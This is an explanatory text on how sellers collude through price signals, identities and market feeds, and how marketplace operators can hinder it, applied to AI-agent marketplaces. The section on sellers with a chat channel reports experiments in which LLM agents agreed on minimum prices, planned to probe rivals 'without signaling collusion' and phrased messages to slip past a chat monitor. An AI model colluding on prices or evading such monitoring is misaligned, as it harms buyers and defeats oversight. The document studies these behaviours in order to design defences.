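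Airlines sent messages mainly through three fields. The first ticket date was the day a fare was due to go on sale, and the last ticket date was the day it was due to end. A footnote designator was a short code, such as "A" or "32", that an airline could attach to a fare. An airline could change or withdraw any of these at no cost.

An airline proposed an increase by filing higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks away and putting the same footnote code on every route involved. Other airlines could file the same fares, suggest different ones, or add routes on which they wanted an increase in return. If some had not agreed as the date approached, the airlines postponed it. They withdrew the old fares only when all had filed the same new fares with the same date. Customers could not buy the proposed fares, so no airline lost a sale while the others decided.

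Airlines could also negotiate an end to each other's discounts. If airline A introduced a cheap fare on a route that mattered to airline B, B would file a similar fare on one of A's profitable routes, set it to expire within days, and attach a footnote code used for nothing else. B might also match A's original discount, with the same code and expiry date. A could accept by putting that date on its own discount, and both cheap fares would then end.

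Every current fare was already public, so airlines could detect price cuts without these fields. They struggled to agree on prices for thousands of routes on which their costs and customers differed. They also needed rivals to recognise a punishment, because one mistaken for a new price cut could have set off a fare war. The Department of Justice argued that the dates and codes helped with both problems and did little for passengers. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time and never saw the footnote codes. The dates changed too often to show when a fare would really end.

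United and USAir settled in December 1992, and the other six airlines settled in March 1994. Investigators estimated that the scheme had inflated ticket prices by up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994). The case never went to trial and the airlines admitted nothing, so the government's account of how they negotiated remains an allegation.

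### Menus, rounding and announcements

The FCC's remedy was "click-box" bidding, in which it calculated an increment for each licence and bidders chose how many increments to add instead of typing an amount. In an early version they had nine choices, which raised the price by roughly 10% to 90%. A bidder would need a sequence of three choices to single out one of 493 markets. On a licence priced at $1 million, each extra increment would add about $100,000, whereas writing "378" in the last digits of a bid adds $378. Click-box bidding did not prevent the kind of retaliation that NorthCoast used, as Cramton and Schwartz point out. The FCC later also hid bidders' names, which makes it harder to retaliate against the right rival.

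Where a fixed menu is impractical, an operator can round prices instead. In the freight marketplace described earlier, carriers see winning prices rounded to the nearest $50, so a bid of $1,378 appears as $1,400, which hides the last digits. Rounding what rivals see is safer than restricting what sellers may offer. If sellers can bid only in coarse steps, they must lower their price by a full step to undercut a rival, and the few permitted prices become obvious choices to settle on, like the round numbers that Dakar's truck operators favoured.

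For the airlines, the main remedy was a ban on announcements that customers could not act on. The settlement, set out in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), prohibited first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates mainly for promotions that an airline also advertised to the public. Airlines could no longer publish empty or duplicate footnotes, or use fare codes to convey anything except the type of fare and its conditions. They also could not file a fare meant only as a signal to rivals, such as one identical to an existing fare but more expensive, which no sensible customer would buy. They could still say in general terms that they expected fares to rise, as long as they named no dates, amounts or routes.

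The settlement separately barred ATPCO from showing one airline's changes to the others before sending them to the reservation systems, and from circulating changes more often than at least one of those systems updated its data. These restrictions are a useful model for an agent marketplace because the operator can enforce them in software without judging anyone's intentions.

One of the arguments against the airlines would be weaker today, because a buyer's AI agent could search the whole fare database for patterns, which a travel agent in 1992 could not do. Advance notice of a price could help such a buyer decide when to buy, if the seller had to honour it. An operator might therefore permit binding notices and ban those that a seller can withdraw, although even a binding notice gives rivals time to match an increase before it takes effect.

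### Sellers with a chat channel

AI agents that negotiate in ordinary language don't need to hide market numbers in their bids if the marketplace lets them write to each other. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a chat channel in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. They used a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers and trade whenever a buyer's bid reaches a seller's asking price.

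Five seller agents with costs of $80 per lot of metal faced five buyer agents who valued a lot at $100. Each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds, at the midpoint between the matched bid and asking price. All agents saw current offers, offers from the last five rounds, and past trades. In the basic version, every agent ran on GPT-4.1, and each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. The instructions told sellers to maximize profit but did not suggest how to use the messages. The researchers ran 10 sessions with messaging and 10 without. They also tested the effects of oversight and of pressure to make a profit, with messaging allowed.

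| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Channel | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Channel and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Channel and pressure | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Channel, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

With the channel, sellers kept their asking prices above $90 on average, and the prices moved closer together over time. Without it, they asked for less than $90 after the first 10 rounds. The effect on trade prices is less certain because the intervals overlap. Sellers earned less with the channel, apparently because they held out for high prices and sold less. Dividing profits by average margins suggests about 43 trades per session with the channel and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

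Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. A price above $90 means that sellers got more than half of the gains from trade, which could happen without collusion. The messages in which sellers urged one another to hold firm and avoid undercutting are better evidence of coordination.

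The researchers pressured sellers by adding a message from the chief executive, which warned them that management was tracking their average trade price and would decommission them if margins were poor. Prices rose to about $96, but profits did not rise. A seller judged on its average price has reason to refuse low bids whatever its rivals do, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the price increase may not be collusion.

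In the oversight condition, another model read the sellers' messages every round and scored them for collusion. The sellers' instructions included a warning that they could lose their licences, and after the first top score they could send at most five characters at a time. Prices fell slightly below their level when sellers had no chat channel. The experiment does not separate the effect of the warning from that of the character limit. When the researchers combined oversight with pressure, prices were as high as under pressure alone. Monitoring the chat may therefore achieve little when an agent's owner pushes hard for high prices.

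The two models in these experiments, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested newer agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). It placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which all had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

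Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings board. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimum prices, because strong competition also drives sellers of identical goods to the same price, and the report does not state how far prices were above cost. The agents may also have chosen the same prices because they were similar. In another of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their code branch the same name. Agents built on one model might find a common price with very little communication, which would limit what an operator gains by closing the chat.

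Communication did not always produce stable cooperation. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They all settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed each other at the same time.

### Structured offers and free text

An operator can remove the chat and require agents to trade through a fixed schema, a form with set fields and permitted values. In the freight marketplace, a carrier's offer might consist of a price, a pickup window chosen from a list and a type of truck. This would remove the chat that agents in these experiments used to propose minimum prices, as well as the footnotes and provisional dates that the airlines used. It would also remove most of the room for hidden messages, in which agents embed a second meaning in text that looks ordinary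 to a reviewer. The schema does not rely on a monitor to recognise these messages, which matters because agents may phrase them with the monitor in mind. One seller in the double auction planned to sound out its rivals "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

A schema still leaves agents free to choose their prices, when to make offers, and which listings to compete for. Agents can signal with all of these, as NorthCoast did in Harrisburg, but they usually risk losing money or a sale. Sellers of one standard product may be able to coordinate through prices alone, since the GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' study kept prices high without exchanging messages. A schema should make more difference where sellers would have to bargain over many routes, customers or products to collude.

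Buyers also lose something when forms replace free text. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded people's belongings in free text. One offered a spray-painted jack-o'-lantern on cardboard, and another praised the handmade look and asked whether the $10 price was flexible. A form could hold the item's size, price and condition, but it would need a field for every question a buyer might ask. A shipper in the freight marketplace may want to explain that the loading dock is hard to reach, or offer one price for delivery by Thursday and a lower one for Friday. If the form has no place for such details, the shipper must leave them out or arrange the deal elsewhere.

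A compromise is to allow free text between a buyer and a seller but not among sellers. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* illustrates the limits of this compromise. Three buyer agents and three seller agents traded for eight rounds with sealed bids and an optional chat. Across 13 models, sellers used the chat to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning. A separate model reviewed the logs and scored 19% to 75% of games at least 7 out of 10 for illegality, depending on the model tested. These scores measure how suspicious the messages looked, not how much prices rose.

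When the experimenters disabled messages among sellers and among buyers, some sellers instead arranged exact bids and asking prices with individual buyers. This may be harmless, since most marketplaces exist so that buyers and sellers can agree on prices, and in some games the seller was undercutting its rivals. But these pairs were also bypassing the auction, and a buyer who talks to several sellers can pass information between them.

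Closing the chat also makes enforcement harder. The agents in these experiments wrote out their agreements in plain language, which is the kind of evidence prosecutors need to prove explicit collusion. If the same agents reach similar prices through a form with no text field, the operator will have only the pattern of prices as evidence.

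## Hiding who the bidders are

A marketplace can publish every bid and price without showing who placed the bids. Hiding names can disrupt collusion because a ring that shares its profits needs to know which member won, and a firm that wants to retaliate needs to know which rival to target.

### Winning under a second name

*The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2009) studies rings whose members can secretly bid under a second name. Bidders register before the auction and receive IDs. One bidder can hold several IDs, for example by getting another company to register on its behalf. The auctioneer chooses one of three registration regimes.

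| Regime | Do bidders see the list of IDs? | Do they see who holds each ID? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Yes | Yes |
| Semitransparent | Yes | No |
| Nontransparent | No | No |

Ring members can tell each other which IDs they use, but they cannot prove that an unclaimed ID is not theirs.

The ring chooses its winner with a version of Graham and Marshall's knockout. If that member wins the auction for less than the second-highest value reported in the knockout, it pays the difference to the ring's organiser. Every member receives an equal share of the expected proceeds. In the earlier example, with values of 10, 8 and 6 and a reserve price of 2, the winner pays 2 to the seller and 6 to the organiser, so it gains 2 plus its share.

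The member with value 10 can do better by secretly registering a second ID and bidding only under that one. It still wins at 2, but its partners think an outsider has won and do not ask for the payment of 6. The member with value 6 can also cheat by reporting a very high value so that the others stay out, then winning at 2 under its second ID and gaining 4. The high bid that protects a ring in a sealed second-price auction does not help here, because the cheat is the ring's chosen winner.

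Marshall and Marx worked out when a ring that collects money only from winners can still collude fully. The table gives their results for auctions that announce the winning ID.

| Format | Transparent | Semitransparent | Nontransparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending, IDs visible during bidding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending, IDs hidden during bidding | Yes | Only if bidders can account for every ID | No |
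| Sealed second-price | Yes | Only if bidders can account for every ID | No |

Under semitransparent registration, a ring that includes every bidder can detect double registration by counting the IDs on the list. If three members see four IDs, they know that somebody has registered twice, and they go back to competing. If there are also outside bidders, the ring can use this check only when the outsiders credibly identify themselves.

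In an ascending auction with visible IDs, the ring can also defend itself by having the members who would normally stay out bid up to their own values while any ID they do not recognise is still active. A cheat with value 10 would then have to pay 8, the same as without a ring. An operator that runs open auctions therefore has to hide the IDs during the bidding, as well as the names behind them.

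This defence may be detectable, because the ring's members all drop out when the last outsider does. Marshall and Marx cite an allegation that established mobile operators did this in a 2006 US spectrum auction, when a joint venture of two satellite television companies stopped bidding for a group of licences. They add that the pattern has many other possible explanations.

These results depend on how the ring collects its money. If it can make members pay whether or not they win, for example by selling one of them the right to be its only bidder, hiding identities makes no difference. But many rings that prosecutors have caught took payments only from winners. Such payments can fail even when everyone knows who won. In a 1985 timber auction, three companies agreed that Astoria Plywood, one of the three, would win and share the logs with the other two. Astoria won, but the companies never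 divided the logs as agreed, and the head of a company that didn't get its share became the government's main witness.

The model also covers only a single auction of one item, whereas bidders who take turns winning over several auctions do not need to pay each other. Marshall and Marx expect hiding identities to work best against rings that exist mainly to rig bids, change membership often and settle payments after each sale. They expect it to have little effect on large cartels such as the citric acid producers of the 1990s, who divided up the market and dealt with each other repeatedly on many matters besides bids.

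### Anonymous bidding for spectrum

The FCC had a different reason to hide names: bidders were using them to retaliate against particular rivals. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives an example from the 2006 auction of licences for advanced wireless services (AWS-1). T-Mobile held the high bid for Hawaii from round 55 until Cavalier Wireless outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile never bid before or afterwards. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and did not bid on Hawaii again.

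The FCC had nearly prevented this. In April 2006 it voted to hide who placed each bid in AWS-1 unless the bidders together qualified to bid for at least three times the spectrum on offer, which it treated as a sign that the auction was likely to be competitive. The ratio came to 3.04, so bidders saw one another's names. According to RCR Wireless News' *Blind-bidding proposal comes down to wire* (2006), the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and several game theorists supported the plan. Many carriers opposed it, though Verizon Wireless did not.

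Small carriers were the loudest opponents of hiding bidders' names, though the rule was meant to protect them from larger carriers. They were unsure what the new spectrum was worth and wanted to see who was bidding on it and how much. According to RCR Wireless News, the FCC replied that bidders now knew far more about the value of licences than they had in the early auctions. Bidders would also still see how many bids each licence attracted. MetroPCS later added that small firms used the names of other bidders to reassure their lenders, and an economist writing for AT&T argued that hiding names would make the allocation less efficient.

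For its next large auction, of 700 MHz licences in 2008, the FCC hid bidders' names regardless of how much competition it expected. After each round it published only the highest bid for each licence, and it revealed the bidders' identities after the auction ended. The FCC's *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007) explains that the aim was to discourage anti-competitive bidding, including attempts to keep out new competitors.

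Another of the FCC's rules against collusion made full secrecy impossible. It prohibited applicants for licences in the same area from discussing their bids, so each applicant had to know who the others were. The FCC therefore sent each applicant the names of the others that had applied in its areas. Bidders had a list of possible rivals but could not see which rival had outbid them.

Bajari and Yeo looked for retaliation in both auctions. They counted cases in which a bidder had just been outbid by a rival and then bid on a licence that the rival clearly wanted but the bidder had shown no interest in. They also applied stricter definitions that excluded cases where the target was ambiguous or the bidder did not act consistently.

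| | AWS-1 (names public) | 700 MHz (names hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Total bids | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Bouts of retaliation, loosest definition | 317 | 275 |
| Bouts of retaliation, strictest definition | 38 | 17 |

On the strictest definition, retaliation fell from 2.3 bouts per 1,000 bids in the AWS-1 auction to 0.5 in the 700 MHz auction, which had more than twice as many bids. Some of the cases are probably coincidences. The method found 17 bouts in the 700 MHz auction even though bidders there could not see whom they were retaliating against, so the AWS-1 count presumably includes some false positives too.

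The 700 MHz auction also differed in having higher minimum opening bids relative to final prices and in allowing package bids on some licences. Bidders almost stopped raising prices by more than the minimum, but this is weak evidence about the effect of anonymity, because the FCC no longer let them choose a larger increase for most licences. Bajari and Yeo say their comparison is not conclusive. The FCC nevertheless limited disclosure again in an auction that it scheduled for 2014.

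Bidders' identities can also leak through channels the designer has overlooked. In its first spectrum auction, the FCC meant to conceal which company was behind each bidder ID. Marshall and Marx report that bidders watched people going in and out of the bidding booths, compared this with the times when new bids appeared, and worked out which company held each ID.

### Alberta's unnamed offers

In Alberta's wholesale electricity market, firms could recognise one another from their offers. Generators offer blocks of electricity at prices from $0 to $999.99 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the market operator accepts the cheapest blocks first until supply meets demand. All generators it calls on in a given hour receive the same price. Between 2010 and 2015, five firms controlled about two thirds of the capacity.

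From 2000 to 2017, the operator published all offers for each hour in the Historical Trading Report about 10 minutes after the hour ended. It left out the firms' names and released them 60 days later. Firms could change their prices until two hours before an hour began, so a firm that read the 5 a.m. offers shortly after 6 a.m. could respond to them in its offers for 9 a.m. onwards.

The consultancy CRA (2011) warned that firms might be able to infer their rivals' offers from this report and other public data. In 2013, Alberta's market monitor alleged that some large firms were "tagging" their offers with recognisable patterns to show rivals that they intended to keep prices high.

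The monitor did not publish the patterns, but *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) identified some. On the first day of each month, TransCanada's prices ended in 6 cents or in 6 cents plus a multiple of 9, such as 15 or 24. The endings changed each day in a seven-day cycle. Only seven of the 100 possible endings fitted the pattern on any given day, but 86.5% of TransCanada's offers above $100 had one of them. A rival that assumed every matching offer above $100 came from TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time. TransCanada used this pattern from around May 2010 until August 2013, the month the monitor published its allegations.

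Capital Power's pattern was a series of at least four offers exactly $1 apart, such as $936, $937, $938 and $939. It appeared in only 10% of hours, when the firm's prices tended to be higher. Rivals would have found this pattern harder to use because ATCO often submitted similar whole-dollar prices. If they had attributed every matching offer to Capital Power, three of the four other large firms would have been right only about a third of the time. ATCO would have been right 80% of the time because it could exclude its own offers.

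Other offers were recognisable without any apparent code. TransAlta made 59% of its offers above $100 at just three prices, and it made more than 99% of all offers at two of those prices. It was also the only firm that offered blocks of exactly 230 MWh above $100, though such sizes may simply reflect the capacity of a power plant.

Brown and colleagues found that two large firms seemed to respond to other firms' offers after the delay expected if they were using the report. One of them responded differently to different rivals, which suggests that it could tell them apart, though recognising a rival does not prove collusion.

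In *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Brown and Eckert (2019) then tested whether each firm's offers maximised its own profit. They compared the firm's expected profit from its actual offers with that from alternatives, holding its rivals' offers fixed. Both TransCanada and Capital Power could have earned more with different offers. Capital Power's forgone profit was largest, at up to 18.5% of its expected hourly profit, when it used its pattern. At those times it moved several generating units to high prices and kept them there all day, and TransCanada raised some of its own offers to just below that level. A third firm, ATCO, also adjusted its offers on those days, but its behaviour was consistent with maximising its own profit.

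This is good evidence of coordination, but it does not establish what the patterns were for. People in the industry told Brown and Eckert that firms might use the patterns to find their own offers quickly in the public data. Employees might also have made up patterns out of boredom.

The regulator decided the case on broader grounds. In May 2017, the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the report. A majority of the commission found that the report had helped firms raise prices above competitive levels in some market conditions, and that firms could use it for signalling. But the majority did not find enough evidence that the report had helped firms coordinate in any specific instance.

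The estimated cost to consumers also includes more than collusion. Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, used confidential records of offer changes to compare actual prices with what prices would have been without the changes firms made after seeing the last report before the deadline. These late changes raised prices by an average of $2.48 per MWh, or 4.2%, which cost consumers about $1.14 billion from 2010 to 2015. Two of the three economists worked for the monitor that had asked for the ban. Some late changes may have had other causes, such as a power plant breaking down. Brown and colleagues criticise similar estimates for assuming that firms would have made the same initial offers if they had known they could not respond to new information.

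Rounding the published prices to the nearest dollar would have removed TransCanada's pattern but not Capital Power's. Rounding to the nearest $50 would have removed Capital Power's too, because all its offers from $936 to $942 would have appeared as $950. The block of 230 MWh would still have pointed to TransAlta unless the operator also rounded or combined the quantities.

### Recognising AI agents

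Hiding names does nothing when there are only two sellers, as in many experiments with pricing agents, because each knows who its rival is. With several sellers of the same product, an agent that sees an anonymous price cut can still respond by cutting its own price, which hurts the seller that cut first along with all the others. Names matter more when agents compete in many markets at once and can retaliate against one rival without affecting the others. They also matter to rings that share money, but the agent experiments described so far did not involve such payments. Marshall and Marx's argument is therefore more relevant to owners who use agents to carry out an explicit agreement than to agents that learn to keep prices high by themselves.

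When agents do have a reason to identify each other, and the marketplace allows free text, they may be able to tell from another agent's wording which language model it uses. Bids might also reveal the model. In Shah and colleagues' sealed first-price auctions, Llama-3-8B bid far from the theoretical prediction, while GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as predicted, so a rival might be able to tell these models apart after seeing enough bids.

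However, recognising the model behind a bid does not always identify the firm. If four of five carriers in a freight marketplace use the same model, recognising it barely narrows down which of them placed the bid. The kind of work a carrier bids for may reveal more. A firm that bids only on refrigerated loads from one port is easy to recognise whatever software it uses, much as TransAlta was recognisable by the size of its blocks.

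Recognition becomes much easier when rivals can link several bids to the same unknown bidder. Suppose that there are five bidders, and one of them ends 30% of its prices in 99 cents, while the others do so 5% of the time. If all five bid equally often, a single price ending in 99 cents has a 60% chance of coming from that bidder:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.6.$$

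If the marketplace gives each bidder a permanent pseudonym and the first three prices under one pseudonym all end in 99 cents, the probability rises to 98%, as long as each price is chosen independently. Assigning new pseudonyms for every auction can prevent rivals from combining evidence this way.

Publishing names later can undo some of this protection. Brown and colleagues point out that Alberta's firms could use the names released after 60 days to check their guesses. An agent could also use old, named bids to train a program that recognises rivals' new ones. An owner could make this harder by often changing how its agent bids, but an owner that wanted rivals to recognise its agent would keep its bidding habits the same.

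### Extra accounts and verifiable IDs

Opening another account for a software agent can be much cheaper than setting up another company. If a marketplace does not check who owns each account, ring members can easily bid under a second name. Marshall and Marx's model suggests that this makes it harder for ring members to trust each other.

But sellers and bidders can also use extra accounts to fake competition. Marshall and Marx describe Russian auctions of oil and gas leases that could go ahead only with at least two registered bidders. Many two-bidder auctions ended after a single bid, and many bidders in two-bidder auctions never won a lease in the data. Some firms apparently registered twice, or had an agent register, to meet the requirement. In the freight marketplace, a shipper might likewise believe it had five competing offers when one carrier had sent them all.

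Some proposals for governing AI agents would make such deception harder by giving each agent a verifiable ID. Anyone dealing with the agent could then check which system it was and who was responsible for it. A shipper could find out whom to hold liable for a lost load, and investigators could trace a harmful agent to its owner.

However, a ring could use the same IDs to police its members. Marshall and Marx's cheat succeeds because members cannot prove that an unknown bidder is not one of them. If the marketplace allowed only one account per owner, and agents could prove to anyone which account was theirs, a ring could require that proof from every member before an auction. It would then know whether a member had won, even if the marketplace never published a name.

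### Pseudonyms for rivals, names for the platform

One compromise is to reveal an agent's owner to some parties but not others. The platform checks who owns an agent when it registers, then assigns it a pseudonym, which is all that rivals see. The platform and the regulator can link the pseudonym to the owner, and a buyer learns a seller's name just before signing a contract with it. Similarly, in the 700 MHz auction, the FCC knew who had placed each bid but did not tell the other bidders until the auction ended.

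Hiding bidders' identities works against a ring only if agents cannot prove to each other which pseudonym they hold. Cryptographers have designed signatures that convince only a chosen recipient, so an agent could identify itself to the platform without getting a proof it could show to others. Owners could still share their login details, so the marketplace would also need a rule against revealing pseudonyms. The FCC warned applicants that publicly disclosing confidential information about bidders' identities or interests might violate its rule against collusion. In ascending auctions, the platform should hide even the pseudonyms during bidding, because a ring that sees them can bid against any it does not recognise.

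The platform could also let an owner hold several pseudonyms, as long as it counts them as one bidder when it tells buyers how many offers they have received. Ring members would still worry that a partner was bidding under another name, but sellers could no longer use extra accounts to fake competition. The platform would have to check for owners who register through other companies, as some of the Russian bidders appear to have done.

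Marshall and Marx suggest publishing results after an auction so that outsiders can check for corruption. In a marketplace where the same agents meet every day, this would also help rivals recognise each other next time. An operator could instead give the named records to a regulator or an independent auditor. Such records were useful in the Alberta research, where the monitor gave Brown and colleagues a version of the offer data that included the firms' names, which let them measure how often a pattern pointed to the right firm.

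Buyers can still reveal a bidder's identity. The shipper knows which carrier collects the load and may tell other carriers, especially if it hopes that naming a cheaper rival will get it a discount.

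## Delayed, averaged and noisy price feeds

An operator that hides names can also make prices less useful to colluders. It can publish them late, as the freight marketplace does seven days after each auction, or replace individual prices with an average. Where demand varies, a seller may be unable to tell whether a rival has cheated, even from a prompt and accurate market price.

### How long a delay must be

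In the earlier example, two sellers split a profit of 100 per period, and a cheat took the whole 100 for one period before the price war began. Suppose now that the other seller learns of the price cut only after $k$ periods. The cheat earns 100 in each of them, so collusion holds when

$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 100\,\frac{1-\delta^k}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta^k \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

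With $n$ sellers, the one half becomes $1-1/n$. The table gives the shortest delay at which this condition fails when sellers set prices daily. In the first two rows, sellers discount the future only because they may stop meeting, for example when one leaves the marketplace.

| Why the future counts for less | Two sellers | Five sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance each day that the relationship ends | 7 days | 3 days |
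| 1% chance each day that the relationship ends | 69 days | 23 days |
| Interest of 10% a year only | 7.3 years | 2.3 years |

Few operators could withhold prices for 69 days, let alone seven years. The seven-day delay in the freight marketplace would stop two carriers from colluding only if there were at least a 9.4% chance each day that their relationship would end.

Faster agents do not change these figures. If an agent reprices every minute, seven days is 10,080 of its periods, but its discount factor from one minute to the next is also much closer to 1. If the interaction has a 1% chance of ending each day, a payoff seven days away is worth 93% as much as one today, however many price changes happen in between. Speed helps colluders when prices are live, because a rival can match a cut within a minute. A seven-day delay removes that advantage, so the agents are like sellers who see each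 other's prices openly but can respond only once a week. Such sellers can still collude if they expect to keep meeting.

A delay does force colluders to punish for longer. If the sellers barely discount the future, a seller that gains 50 a day by cheating for 60 days must then lose 50 a day for at least 60 days, and the sellers that punish it lose the same amount. A ring that cannot commit to such a long price war might fail even though, according to the table, it could survive.

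These calculations also assume that sellers cannot spot a price cut sooner from their own lost sales.

### Large orders, early exits and short horizons

Delay matters more when a single order is large. Suppose two colluding sellers have a 1% chance each day of no longer facing each other, and an unusually big contract comes up that they would normally share equally. If each sees the other's prices the next day, a seller that undercuts its rival to take the whole contract risks future profits equal to 49.5 days of the whole market's normal profit. It gains only the rival's half of the contract, so cheating pays only if the contract is worth more than 99 days of that profit. With a 30-day delay, the cheat can also undercut its rival on ordinary sales for another 29 days before the price war starts, so a contract worth 49 days of profit is enough to end the collusion.

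Participants that come and go are also harder to punish for undercutting. A carrier that plans to leave the marketplace next week need not fear retaliation if its prices are published after it has gone. Agents may leave more readily than firms with depots and staff, although an owner that closes one agent's account and opens another is still the same competitor.

An agent's planning horizon may be much shorter than its owner's. Suppose its owner instructs it to maximise total profit over the next 30 days and ignore everything later. A price cut gains it 50 a day until the prices appear in the feed and costs it 50 a day for the rest of the 30 days, so the cut is profitable if the delay is longer than 15 days. But the operator usually cannot see these instructions, and an owner that wanted its agent to collude could lengthen the horizon.

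### What an average hides

Averaging prices across sellers can hide who changed a price, while averaging across periods can hide when it changed. Suppose four carriers have settled on $1,000 for a standard load and one cuts its price to $920. The average falls to $980, so the other three can tell that somebody has cheated, but not who. If the operator rounds the average to the nearest $50, the published figure stays at $1,000 and doesn't reveal the cut.

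With only two carriers, each can calculate the other's price from their average price unless the operator rounds the average or mixes in other data. For example, a carrier that charged $1,000 and sees an average of $960 knows its rival charged $920.

An average over several periods instead hides the timing of a price cut. If one rival charges $1,000 on six days and $920 on the seventh, its weekly average is about $989. The other carriers can see that the price fell but not on which day, and by then the cheat has already profited. If the cut lasts all week, the average shows the full cut.

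### Telling a price cut from a slow day

Averages are much harder to interpret when prices also move for reasons other than cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand. A low price may mean that a member has overproduced or that demand has fallen.

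Cartel members can't ignore low prices, because each could then cheat and blame weak demand. But if they responded with a permanent price war, the first slump would end the cartel. In Green and Porter's solution, they start a temporary price war whenever the price falls below a threshold, then go back to colluding. These price wars happen even though nobody has cheated, and they are necessary because members could otherwise cheat without being punished.

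The two-seller example shows how much this costs. Suppose that a daily market report looks suspicious with probability $f$ when both sellers are honest and with probability $q$ when one has cheated. A cheat gains 50. To deter it, a price war must cost each seller at least $50/(q-f)$. Honest sellers also set off a price war with probability $f$ every day, so the most that each can earn on an average day of collusion, after allowing for the expected cost of price wars, is

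$$50 - 50\,\frac{f}{q-f}.$$

With a fairly precise report, where $f$ is 5% and $q$ is 80%, this comes to about 47, and a price war of two days is enough. If the operator blurs the report so that $f$ is 20% and $q$ is 40%, a price war must cost at least 250 to deter cheating. Honest sellers would then have a 20% chance of setting one off each day, so they would lose 50 a day on average, which is all of their profit.

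In this example, collusion pays only if cheating more than doubles the chance of a suspicious report, however patient the sellers are. Blurring the data can therefore prevent collusion that no practical delay would prevent. The calculation assumes that the sellers can punish cheating only by fighting a price war that hurts both equally. If they could tell who had cheated, they could make that seller pay the other and keep their prices high.

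Demand data can undo the blurring of prices, since carriers that know how many loads shippers posted last week can judge whether a low price reflects weak demand. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) contrasts Green and Porter's model with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which firms can see the state of demand. In the latter model, price wars occur in booms instead of slumps, because a firm gains more from cheating when demand is high. An operator that averages prices to hinder collusion should be careful about publishing detailed demand figures alongside them.

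### How slower news can help colluders

When a price report is noisy, releasing it later can make collusion easier. In the earlier example, the two sellers gained nothing from colluding when the operator released a blurred report every day. Suppose the operator instead releases two days' reports together every second day. The sellers can then agree that they will start a price war only if both reports look suspicious. If neither seller cheats, this happens with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If one seller cheats on one of the two days, the probability doubles to 8%.

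A price war must now cost 1,250 to deter cheating, so it must last about 50 days. But honest sellers expect to lose 4% of 1,250, or 50, every two days instead of every day, so they keep an average of 25 a day, half of the full collusive profit. The same threat also deters a seller from cheating on both days, which would gain it 100 but raise the chance of a price war to 16%.

The scheme works because neither seller sees the first day's report before choosing its second day's price. If the reports came daily, a first report with no sign of cheating would rule out a price war, so both sellers could safely cheat the next day.

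*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period between moves, and a shorter lag before players learn what has happened. When players can observe each other perfectly, all three make cooperation easier. When the information is noisy and the interest rate is low, lowering the rate further still makes cooperation easier, but faster moves and faster reports make it harder.

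Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved a more extreme result in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. In the limit of very fast reactions, two firms selling the same product cannot collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, if the firms can adjust their output quickly in response, and if the market price depends only on their total output, so it cannot reveal which of them has cheated.

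This happens because an average price over a minute is far noisier than an average over a day. If the firms shorten the period by a factor of 100, the gain from cheating in one period falls by the same factor. But the chance of a false alarm that they must accept in each period to deter cheating falls only by a factor of about 10. False alarms therefore become roughly ten times as frequent per day, and as the period shrinks further, the resulting price wars use up all the profit from collusion. Payments between the firms do not help, because a low price does not show which firm should pay.

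The firms would do better to ignore short-term prices and review a longer average, but they cannot trust each other to do so. If the price were high in the first hour, each would produce more, knowing that the average would probably stay above the threshold. If it were low, each would leave the other to cut back. An operator that publishes only a weekly average solves this problem for the firms, provided they have no other source of up-to-date prices.

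The lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal feed additive in the 1990s, first set a target price and watched whether the market reached it. When prices fell, the European producers blamed the American firm ADM, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was in fact overproducing, but the price didn't show which firm was responsible. The cartel then had a trade association collect each firm's output every month, and a firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that the monthly figures gave members slower information than prices did, but showed which firm had cheated.

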